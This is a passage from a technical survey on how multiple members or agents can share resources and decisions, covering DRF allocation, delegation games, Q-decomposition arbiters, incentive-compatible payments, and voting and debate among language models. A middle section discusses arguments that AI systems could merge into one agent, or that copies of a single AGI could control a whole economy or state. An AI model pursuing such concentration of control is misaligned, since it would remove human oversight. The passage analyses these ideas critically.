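Members whose work can run side by side, such as tenants who lend each other idle GPUs, may not need a joint objective. The simplest way to share a cluster is to split it into identical bundles of processors and memory, but *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) explains that users then hold resources they don't need while others wait for them.

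*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule that avoids this. A user's dominant resource is the one it takes the largest fraction of, and the rule gives users equal shares of their dominant resources. Whenever capacity becomes free, the scheduler runs a task for the user with the smallest share of its dominant resource.

The standard example, which appears in the slides for their talk, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is one ninth of the processors and two ninths of the memory, so memory is its dominant resource. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so its dominant resource is processors, of which it takes a third. If user 1 runs y tasks and user 2 runs z, the rule makes y and z as large as possible, subject to

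- y + 3z ≤ 9 (processors)
- 4y + z ≤ 18 (memory)
- 2y/9 = z/3 (equal dominant shares).

The solution is y = 3 and z = 2. User 1 gets 3 processors and 12 GB, user 2 gets 6 processors and 2 GB, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. With half the machine each, they could run only 2.25 and 1.5 tasks, so sharing lets both run a third more. This follows the joining condition at n = 2 and p = 1, because each user runs two thirds as many tasks as it could with the whole machine, and 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. Users who needed the same resource would each get half and gain nothing from sharing. But the users give up machine time, and every task they run serves their own goal completely.

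Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, list the rule's four guarantees. Its allocations are Pareto-optimal, and it also provides:

- Sharing incentives: each user does at least as well as it would with an equal split of the resources.
- Envy-freeness: no user would prefer another's allocation.
- Strategyproofness: no user can gain by misstating what its tasks need.

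Other natural rules fail some of these. One rule adds up each user's shares of all the resources and makes the totals equal. Suppose two users share a machine with 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. The first user's tasks each need 2 processors and 2 GB, and the second's each need 1 processor and 2 GB. The first user would get only 43% of both resources, so it would do better with half the machine to itself. Another rule gives the users equal endowments and lets them trade at market prices. In the standard example, the market leaves no memory idle, but it gives 91% of the memory to user 1 and only 55% of the processors to user 2. If user 2 claimed to need 2 GB for each task, its share of the processors would rise to 60%. The market outcome maximises the product of the two users' task counts, much as Nash's rule would, and can reward false reports in the same way. Ghodsi and colleagues give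 real cases of users gaming allocation rules. When one company reserved dedicated machines for users who kept them busy, users ran pointless loops to raise their utilisation.

Parkes and colleagues extend the rule to members who contribute different amounts. Each member does at least as well as it would with only the share of each resource that it contributed, so it loses nothing by joining instead of keeping its own hardware. The researchers also prove that no group of members can lie so that all of them benefit, although one member can sometimes lie to help another without making itself worse off.

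The rule can reduce total output, though. Suppose one user needs only processors, another needs only memory, and 98 others need both in equal proportion. If each user's utility is its share of its dominant resource, giving all the processors to the first and all the memory to the second would yield a total of 2. The rule gives all 100 users a share of 1/99, for a total of about 1.01. With m types of resource, the rule may achieve only about 1/m of the best possible total. Parkes and colleagues show that the same worst case applies to every rule that provides sharing incentives, envy-freeness or strategyproofness. That loss seems reasonable for members who want a reason to join, since the allocation with the highest total would give 98 of the 100 users nothing.

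The guarantees also depend on users being able to run fractions of tasks. If each task needs a complete bundle of resources, no rule can combine Pareto optimality, strategyproofness and sharing incentives. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) objects that the theory ignores jobs arriving and finishing. A job that gets more resources ends sooner, so a user may benefit from a false report over time in ways that the static results don't cover.

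Where sharing works, a joint objective has to fit the members better to be worth choosing. In the standard example, two members can each get 4/3 by sharing. At p = 1, this raises the fit they would need from a joint policy from above 0.5 to above 0.67. The threshold is about 0.54 at p = 1.3. At p = 0.5 it is 0.94, and few compromises are likely to serve both members that well.

### When separate agents get in each other's way

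Members who share hardware still have their own agents, and those agents may still interfere with each other. The same is true in the delegation games that Sourbut and colleagues study, where each principal hands its decisions to its own agent and the agents then play a game. The researchers measure four properties of these games, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Sourbut and colleagues shift and rescale both utility functions to remove the arbitrary units, then use the distance between them to score alignment from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.

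*Individual capability* is how well an agent responds to what the others are doing. An agent that scores 0.9 gets at least 90% of the way from its worst available response to its best.

*Collective alignment* is how close the agents' preferences are to the group's, as measured by average utility. Agents with stronger preferences count for more.

*Collective capability* measures how well the agents overcome their selfish incentives. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. If all the agents respond perfectly, collective capability is the share they close of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best average payoff they could reach.

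High collective alignment does not guarantee high welfare. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games between two perfectly capable agents, each perfectly aligned with its principal, collective alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the welfare lost in the only equilibrium is arbitrarily close to the maximum possible.

The traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how this can happen. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they want nearly the same outcomes. But if both plan to name 100, each would do better with 99, which pays 101. Each then has a reason to name 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where both name 2.

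A shared decision process would name 100 for both players. Each would get 100 instead of 2, a gain of 98. A process devoted to one player could get that player only 101, so dilution is 1. Cases like this favour delegation most strongly, because the members agree on almost everything but still do badly as separate agents. The example doesn't show that they need a single agent, since any other way of enforcing an agreement to name 100 would work equally well.

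Small errors can do just as much harm. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that for any departure from perfect play, however small, there is a game where perfect players all get their best outcome but slightly imperfect players may end up close to their worst. They add that many games are much more robust to such errors.

Their main theorem gives an upper bound on how much welfare the principals can lose. The bound adds up the losses from agents misaligned with their principals, from individual mistakes and from failure to cooperate. It also includes a term for agents whose preferences differ in strength from their principals' preferences. Suppose agent A cares twice as strongly about its payoffs as its principal does, while agent B cares as strongly as its own principal. The agents may then cooperate perfectly and still choose a point on the frontier that doesn't maximize the principals' total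 welfare. The problem of weights therefore also arises implicitly, through the agents' utility functions.

In experiments on random games with about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute alignment's larger effect to the ease of coordinating in small games, so it may not hold for large projects. Observers could also estimate alignment much more accurately than capability, because they can compare preferences after seeing only some payoffs, but judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have done instead. A prospective member may therefore find it easier to judge how much its goal overlaps with others' than how much pooling will improve results.

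### The case for very large mergers

Most problems in these games come from agents having different goals. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post, Dai (2008) suggests that AI systems could remove the problem by becoming one agent. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each has private information. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise because employees don't fully share the company's goals.

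Dai argues that AI systems could avoid both by building a joint successor that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. They would have to check the successor only once, while building it, which seems easier to Dai than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Fixed costs and network effects favour large companies, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, so companies stop growing at some point. If every worker were an AGI aligned with the chief executive, the company would avoid nearly all the costs of differing values, such as monitoring staff, and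 could grow much larger. Dai suggests that the most efficient economy might even be one in which copies of a single AGI control everything. Some countries might then nationalise their productive resources and put one AGI in charge, to outcompete countries that don't.

In terms of the model at the start of this section, Dai claims that p could stay above 1 at sizes where human organisations run into diminishing returns. Even members with strictly rival goals would then gain by merging. But in the 2019 argument, the efficiency comes from copies that already share one goal, usually that of whoever controls them. This gives someone with a different goal no reason to hand over resources, and a company that the state nationalises has not chosen to join. Only the 2008 argument is about members who compromise, and they would still have to agree on weights.

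Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the 2019 argument compelling if people can build AGI aligned with its users, but he doubted that differing values were the main problem. In his experience of large companies, disagreement with the company's aims was a smaller problem than a plan too large and complex to understand easily. Even perfectly aligned workers would have to communicate such a plan. Dai replied that aligned divisions could run much like separate companies, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination adds value, so a merged organisation would do at least as well as its parts would separately.

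Shah objected that divisions inside one firm no longer compete with outside firms, so nobody learns which ones are inefficient, though he guessed the effect was small. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost more than it contributed. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest are a bigger problem than communication. Dai was still not certain, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even agents with identical values may coordinate badly. A large plan can fail through confusion alone, even when values match. The traveller's dilemma is not an example of this, because its players' values differ slightly.

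They disagreed more about what would stop such mergers. Shah expected existing antitrust laws to restrain companies, and thought the greater danger was a government gaining power that its people could no longer control. Dai expected competition between countries to weaken those laws. Shah asked what the countries would be competing for, since a less efficient country doesn't disappear. Dai said it would lose bargaining power and influence over the long-term future. Shah replied that unless some process eliminated the losers, governments would have to foresee this argument and trust it enough to act, although he agreed that military competition would put pressure on them.

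Specialisation is another difficulty. Dai compares AGI with software emulations of human brains, which the researcher Carl Shulman had discussed earlier. An organisation that assigned each task to the emulation best at it would have workers with different values. Using copies of one emulation would avoid this, but the work would be less skilled. Dai thinks that copies of an AGI could probably specialise without losing their shared values. If training for a specialism also changed what a copy wanted, coordination costs would return as the organisation grew.

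Averaging utility functions also assumes that AI systems have utility functions they can find and combine, which is doubtful for language models. Members could instead train a successor on examples of what each of them prefers, but checking that the successor follows the agreed weights would be much harder than checking a formula. If members can't check this reliably, merging loses the advantage Dai claims it has over trading, because each member would have to keep monitoring the successor after handing over all its resources.

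## Arbiters that combine the members' evaluations of each action

An arbiter requires less of members than a joint successor does, because each member keeps its own goal and software. At every step, each member reports how good each available action would be for it, and the arbiter takes the action with the highest total.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed this design for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They meant it for one complex agent built from simpler ones, but it works the same way if the parts belong to different owners.

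### How Q-decomposition works

A Q-value is the long-run value of taking a particular action in a particular state. It counts the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the member expects afterwards. Each member in Q-decomposition has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. One step goes as follows:

1. Each member observes the state and reports its Q-value for every action.
2. The arbiter adds the reports for each action, multiplied by the members' weights if they have any, and takes the action with the highest total.
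3. Each member observes the result, receives its own reward and revises its Q-value for that action.

If A and B's only decision is which project to run, the totals are the same weighted sums as before, and equal weights again select project 2. Russell and Zimdars say that this design has advantages over one in which members only recommend actions. With recommendations alone, for example, A would recommend project 1 and B would recommend project 3, so the arbiter would never learn that project 2 suits both fairly well.

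Separate learning can also make each member's task much smaller. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can occupy 15,625 combinations of squares. A member that handles only the search for food needs to track just the rabbit and the food, which can occupy 625 combinations.

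### How an arbiter can end up waiting forever

Whether the arbiter chooses well depends on how the members learn. After each action, a member moves its estimate of that action's value towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. A member using the Q-learning rule bases that future value on the next action it would choose itself, while one using the Sarsa rule bases it on the action the arbiter actually takes. The Q-learning member therefore calculates as if it will choose every later action, a mistake Russell and Zimdars call the illusion of control.

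Suppose going left gives A a reward of 1, going right gives B a reward of 1, and either move ends the episode. Waiting gives neither member a reward and leaves the state unchanged. Both members have a discount factor of 0.9.

| Action | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, if each expects to choose the next move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
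| Wait, if the arbiter will go left next | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wait, if the arbiter will flip a coin next | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

With Q-learning, A expects to go left after waiting and B expects to go right. Their reports for waiting add up to 1.8, so the arbiter waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it waits again, and both members get nothing.

Sarsa corrects this. If both members start with a value of 0.9 for waiting and the arbiter keeps waiting, each full update multiplies their estimates by 0.9. The total falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then to 1.46, and after six updates it is below 1, so the arbiter moves. Once the members' estimates reflect that the arbiter will move next time, waiting is worth at most 0.9 in total, so the arbiter no longer delays the move.

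In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call a state where this happens an attractor. In an example like this one, the arbiter gets stuck whenever the discount factor is greater than the larger reward divided by the sum of the two rewards. The threshold is 0.5 for equal rewards and 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because waiting has the highest total by a wide margin.

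The same error can occur even when no action is labelled "wait". Laroche and colleagues describe a player with a wall to the south and fruit two steps away to the north, east and west, with one member for each fruit. Stepping towards one fruit moves the player away from the other two. At a discount factor of 0.9, the members' values add up to about 2.36 for each of those steps and 2.43 for walking into the wall, so the player walks into the wall indefinitely. In other cases the agent may keep moving without ever reaching a goal.

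Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot arise if no action is ever worse for any member than losing a turn. This condition holds in some scheduling problems, where work on one job only delays the others, but not in navigation, where a step towards one goal can lead away from another. A low enough discount factor also prevents attractors if the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. With four possible actions, the discount factor must be 1/3 or less, which makes the members very short-sighted. Even without attractors, the arbiter may end up with a poor policy if the members use Q-learning.

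### When the arbiter finds the best joint policy

Russell and Zimdars' main result is that if every member learns with Sarsa, the arbiter reaches a policy that is optimal for the sum of the members' rewards. Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for members that evaluate the arbiter's current policy. Each member's Q-values then measure its expected return under that policy, so the weighted sum across members measures the policy's expected return on the joint objective. Because the arbiter always takes the action with the highest sum, these sums satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which only the values of an optimal policy satisfy.

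The result depends on several conditions:

- The joint reward is a weighted sum of the members' rewards, with fixed weights.
- All members have the same discount factor.
- Every member observes the full state.
- Learning meets the usual conditions for Sarsa. Roughly, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, explores less and less over time, and revises its estimates by ever smaller steps.

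The second condition excludes members who differ in patience, for whom fixed weights can lead to endless procrastination. The third removes much of the saving from separate learning. A member that tracks only the food cannot predict when the arbiter will run from the wolf, so it has to guess. Laroche and colleagues cannot guarantee that learning converges when members guess the arbiter's next action, although it always converged in their experiments.

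Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence for a wider class of methods that includes Q-decomposition, and report that their proof relaxes some earlier assumptions. In their methods, too, every member learns from the arbiter's next choice. They warn that a single member's numbers have no meaning until the arbiter combines them. This warning seems too strong for plain Q-decomposition once the arbiter's policy has settled, because each member's value is then its expected discounted reward under the joint policy.

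Those values help a member decide whether to stay. If the member also runs Q-learning, it learns what a policy serving it alone would earn with the same actions. The difference between the two values is its dilution. In the example above, if the arbiter goes left, B's value is 0 under the joint policy and 1 under its own, so B's dilution is 1 and A's is 0.

### Tests in a maze

Laroche and colleagues tested these learning rules in a simple version of the video game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that wander at random. The player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. The game has about 10²⁸ states, too many for a table, but the member assigned to each fruit needs to track only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there.

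When the members assumed they would control future moves and used a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple learner with no separate members. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made the play nearly optimal. Members that estimated the arbiter's real policy did about as well with a discount factor of 0.9. With noisy rewards, they outperformed the members with the lower discount factor, even when their own noise had 100 times the variance.

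The researchers also tried members that expect every future move to be random. These members can't create attractors because they never expect to be in charge, but they are too cautious near danger. They would refuse to cross a bridge, since someone who moved at random on it might fall off. In the maze, they rarely collected all the fruit.

Members with the illusion of control may still be useful when data are scarce. In a separate experiment on a 5 × 5 grid, Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 examples of state values. The network collected fruit better when it learned the sum of the members' selfish values than when it learned the true optimal values. The true values would have been better for a perfect learner, but they were harder to learn. The advantage of the selfish values disappeared as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors became common.

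### Correcting members that learned alone

Sometimes members have already learned their values separately, and retraining them together would be expensive. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the old values and train a neural network to estimate what is wrong with their total. The arbiter then uses

corrected value = combined value from the members + learned correction.

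They tried this on a car avoiding pedestrians and on boats sharing a fishery. In both cases the corrected arbiter did better than the uncorrected one, and better than a policy trained on the whole problem from scratch. The fishery shows another way selfish values can mislead an arbiter. If each boat's values assume a selfish policy, an arbiter that adds them up can cause overfishing, which leaves all the boats worse off.

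Bouton and colleagues also consider an arbiter that scores each action by the lowest report instead of the sum. In the car example, an action's score then depends on the pedestrian it is most likely to harm, while a sum gives equal weight to someone at a safe distance. The lowest-report rule is more cautious, but it doesn't prevent endless waiting. In the left-or-right example with Q-learning, the lowest report is 0 for either move and 0.9 for waiting, so the arbiter keeps waiting.

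### Recent uses

Developers can also use separate values to change an agent's priorities after training. In *Strategy Masking* (2025), an agent learns a value for each component of its reward, and a "mask" determines how much each component counts when the agent acts. Training updates every component's value using the action that the masked agent would choose next, which avoids the illusion of control. Operators can later adjust the mask, for example to suppress unwanted behaviour.

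For members of a shared process, changing the mask amounts to changing the weights. The learned values still describe the old policy. If these values are accurate, choosing the best action under the new weights gives a policy at least as good as the old one by those weights, but it may not be the best available until the members have learned again.

Modular learning may make agents less sensitive to how their designers write the reward. In simulations of robot swarms, *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) compares a reward that aligns each robot's goal with the swarm's to a purely self-interested one. Robots with a modular learner did about as well with either reward, while robots with a non-modular learner did much worse with the self-interested one. The researchers can't yet explain this result, so it may not carry over to other tasks.

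### Strict priorities

Some members' goals may have to come first, such as safety in a robot that also has work to do. Giving safety a larger weight isn't enough, because a less important goal with large enough rewards can still outweigh it. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, rank the goals instead. The arbiter first rules out every action that scores more than a set amount below the best action for the top goal, then does the same for the next goal, and so on. The lowest-ranked goal determines the choice among the remaining actions.

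Suppose A ranks first among the members sharing the cluster. With an allowance of 1, only project 1 is close enough to A's best, so B gets nothing. With an allowance of 3, project 2 is also permitted, and B picks it. The allowance is the most that A can lose, relative to its best option, in a single decision. Over many decisions, with a discount factor of 0.9, these losses can add up to ten times the allowance.

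Rietz and colleagues train the learner for the lowest-ranked goal as if it chose the actions, because it does choose among those that the higher-ranked goals permit. They prove that this leads to the best policy within the permitted actions when the learner can store a value for every state and action. They also demonstrate the method on simulated robots, where they have to approximate the values.

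### Members whose scales cannot be compared

Adding the members' Q-values makes sense only if they are in the same units. In Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit world, the member that avoids the wolf might have been written by a programmer who used larger numbers for rewards. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied that member's rewards by ten, the summing arbiter settled at a clearly lower score. Gupta, Anand and colleagues address the same problem for members that use deep neural networks in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

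Simpkins and Isbell recount an argument from 2006 by Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas that no arbiter can avoid this problem without giving up something else. With three or more actions, none can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of members.
- If every member prefers the same action, the arbiter chooses it.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
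- Rescaling one member's Q-values makes no difference.
- No member always gets its way.

The argument applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about combining individual rankings into a social one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that Arrow's original version had two other conditions in place of the unanimity condition. An option must not fall in the social ranking because individuals rank it higher, and the social ranking must not be fixed regardless of what individuals want.

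Arrow's theorem applies to Q-values even though they contain more information than rankings. Suppose A reports 10 for one action and 7 for another. If the zero and the unit of A's scale are both arbitrary, A could equally have reported 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0. The arbiter could make some sense of the gap by comparing it with A's values for other actions, but the third condition forbids that, so the arbiter can use only the fact that A prefers the first action.

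Each of the arbiters below escapes the theorem by giving up one condition.

| Arbiter | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of Q-values | Rescaling a member's reports changes the choice |
| Sum after putting each member's reports on a scale from 0 to 1 | A third action can change the choice between two others |
| Nash's product of gains | The choice between two actions depends on the outside options |
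| Strict priority with no allowance | The top-ranked member always gets its way |

The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle for members who have already bargained over weights, because they have agreed on how to compare their scales. It matters more when some comparisons seem impossible. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right, and the theories play much the same role as members do here. It suggests first adding up the theories that share a scale into one "virtual" theory, then using a different method to settle the conflicts that remain. Members who share a scale could likewise combine their reports before resolving conflicts with the other members.

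In Simpkins and Isbell's method, Arbi-Q, the arbiter has its own reward, which it uses to learn which member to follow in each state. It then takes that member's preferred action, ignoring the size of the members' Q-values. In the rabbit world, it learned to follow the wolf-avoiding member when the wolf was near and the food-seeking member otherwise. Multiplying the first member's rewards by ten did not hurt performance, and it made no difference whether the members used Sarsa or Q-learning.

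But somebody has to choose the arbiter's reward. In the rabbit world it was 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. These values already set the trade-off between food and safety. A programmer can choose them for a rabbit, but members with different goals would have to negotiate them, and so would be bargaining over a joint objective again.

### Exaggerated reports and payments

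Unlike software modules with mismatched scales, members with their own interests have a reason to exaggerate. If A reports that project 1 is worth 14 instead of 10, the totals become 14, 13 and 8, and A gets its favourite project. B can respond by claiming 15 for project 3, and nothing stops the claims from rising further. Checking that each member runs the agreed learning software doesn't help, because a member can exaggerate in the reward function that the software learns from.

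Simpkins and Isbell suggest that the condition about third actions prevents dishonest reports from affecting the choice. This can't be right in general, since a plain sum meets the condition and still rewards exaggeration. Asking for rankings instead of numbers wouldn't solve the problem either. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that uses the members' rankings to choose among three or more possible outcomes either always gives one particular member its way or sometimes lets a member gain by lying.

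Payments can remove the incentive to misreport. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, each member pays the amount by which its participation reduces the total value the others get. Suppose A's and B's utilities are both in dollars and the arbiter maximises their sum. If both report honestly, it chooses project 2. B gets $6 but would have got $8 if the arbiter had ignored A's utility, so A pays $2. A gets $7 but would have got $10 if the arbiter had ignored B's utility, so B pays $3. With two members, each one's payment equals the other's dilution.

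If A now exaggerates to get project 1, B gets nothing and A pays 8. That leaves A with 2, compared with 5 if it had been honest. More generally, A ends up with its own value for the chosen project plus B's reported value, minus 8. A's report can't change the 8, so A does best when the arbiter maximises the sum of A's true value and B's reported value, which the arbiter does if A reports honestly.

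The members need some form of money for this, and each must value an extra unit of it equally no matter how much it already has. The arbiter also has to find the true maximum of the sum of the reported values. If it only approximates the maximum, as learned arbiters usually do, a member may benefit from lying. Finally, the arbiter must know how well the others would do without each member in turn. Sarsa values describe only the policy the arbiter follows, so a group of ten would have to learn ten more joint policies to calculate the payments.

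The money should also go to someone outside the group. If B received A's payment, B could raise it from 2 to 6 by claiming that project 3 is worth 12, and the arbiter would still choose project 2. Project 2 leaves A and B a total of 10 better off than their outside options, but 5 of that leaves the group as payments. Both would still join, since A keeps 5 and B keeps 3, compared with 2 and 1 on their own.

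Groups of members can also defeat the scheme by lying together. Suppose a third member, C, has the same preferences as B, and B and C each claim that project 3 is worth 100. C's claim would lead the arbiter to choose project 3 even without B, so B pays nothing. C pays nothing for the same reason, and A gets 0.

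## Ensembles that average or vote over the members' choices

In an ensemble, each member reports the action it would choose, or its probability of choosing each action, and a fixed rule averages the reports or counts them as votes. This requires less from members than an arbiter, which needs a number from each member for every action, and members can exaggerate those numbers. Developers mostly use ensembles where the members share a goal and differ only in their guesses, as when several models answer the same exam question.

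### Why a majority can beat its members

Suppose three members each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such members, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if members are independent and better than chance, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

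The margin of the vote also affects how likely the majority is to be right. If each member is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) explains. Fourteen members who are each right 70% of the time are right 93.8% of the time as a group, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. With three such members, a unanimous vote is right 92.7% of the time, but a 2–1 vote is right only 70% of the time, no better than asking one member.

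### Errors that members share

These gains shrink if the same questions mislead everyone. Suppose each member is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right only 75.7% of the time. No group of any size gets above 80%, because a large group is almost always wrong on the misleading questions. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, a group's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right as the group grows.

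A common way to measure the loss is to count effective votes. If n members' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members count as about ten. In the example above the correlation is about 0.43, so adding members can never yield more than 2.3 effective votes.

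Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas picking wrong options at random would have led them to agree a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

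Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, but would have reached about 94% if the models had made the same kinds of error independently. Standard corrections, such as giving more accurate models more weight, closed at most 11% of this gap. The panel's best member scored 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. When all the models agreed, they were still right only 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

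A group whose members err more independently does not always vote more accurately. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. A group of eleven frontier and small open models had the equivalent of 3.8 independent votes. The three frontier models' vote was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%. On a second dataset, where those three were right only 71% of the time, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Diversity seems to help most when no member is much better than the others.

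When the best member is known, following it may therefore work better than voting. The gap between members can be large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%. But identifying the best member requires questions with known answers. Without them, a vote at least protects the group from relying on a bad member.

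On other tasks, agreement between different models is a strong sign that an answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used this agreement to choose among twelve answers that one model had generated for each problem. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for choosing the most frequent of the twelve answers. The paper attributes the gain to errors being less correlated across models than within one model.

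### Voting compared with debate

Members can also discuss a question before they vote. In a multi-agent debate, each model answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much the discussion adds. Five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 76.9% across seven tests when they voted on their first answers without debating. The best of nine debate settings averaged 73.8%, and one copy working alone averaged 72.1%. On arithmetic, accuracy fell from 99% for the vote on first answers to 67% after three rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers.

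Choi and colleagues explain this by treating an agent's belief as a tally. Suppose an agent has seven points for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 70% of the time. It then hears from a peer with the same tally and adds a point for whatever the peer answers. Its belief in the right answer rises to 8/11 if the peer is right, which has probability 0.7, and falls to 7/11 otherwise. The expected value is still 0.7, so listening to the peer does not make the agent more accurate on average.

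The argument assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. Debate can help when one member knows more. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) paired the small Llama 3.1-8B with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 on math competition problems. After the two exchanged reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54% and DeepSeek's from 70% to 72%.

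Among copies of the same model, much of the apparent benefit of debate may come from the chance to revise an answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had some agents revise their work after seeing only their own earlier answer, and others after seeing answers to unrelated questions. Revision without peers raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy with real debate was always within 3 points of that result. Debate also made the answers more alike. On free-form mathematics problems, thirty agents working without peers produced about six effectively different answers, while thirty debating agents produced fewer than two. Of the changes tested, only mixing models from different families raised the limit on the number of effectively different answers. Most of the models were small, so the figures may not apply to frontier systems.

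Similar members can also mislead each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal account of why a model more readily adopts a wrong answer that resembles its own typical mistakes. It therefore makes sense to record every member's first answer before any discussion, so that the process can still count independent votes.

### When agents have really agreed

A process that lets its members deliberate needs a rule for when to stop. Ruan and colleagues give an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange reasoning, the first agent finds its mistake, and the majority switches to 13, the correct answer. Their protocol therefore accepts an answer only if enough agents support it for several rounds in a row. On school mathematics problems, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy, and requiring two rounds gave about 98%. Requiring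 more rounds took longer without improving the result.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that answers never get worse from round to round, but they assume that an agent shown several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. This assumption fails in the arithmetic debates in Choi and colleagues' experiment, where most copies started with the right answer and many then abandoned it.

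Agents may fail to agree even when they have no stake in the outcome. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number and asked the group to settle on any one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another, and none tried to disrupt the process. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and most of the failed groups ran out of time. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. With the larger of the two models tested, mentioning that saboteurs might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models were small. The problem may also be easy to fix with ordinary software. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that adding filters from classical distributed computing restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

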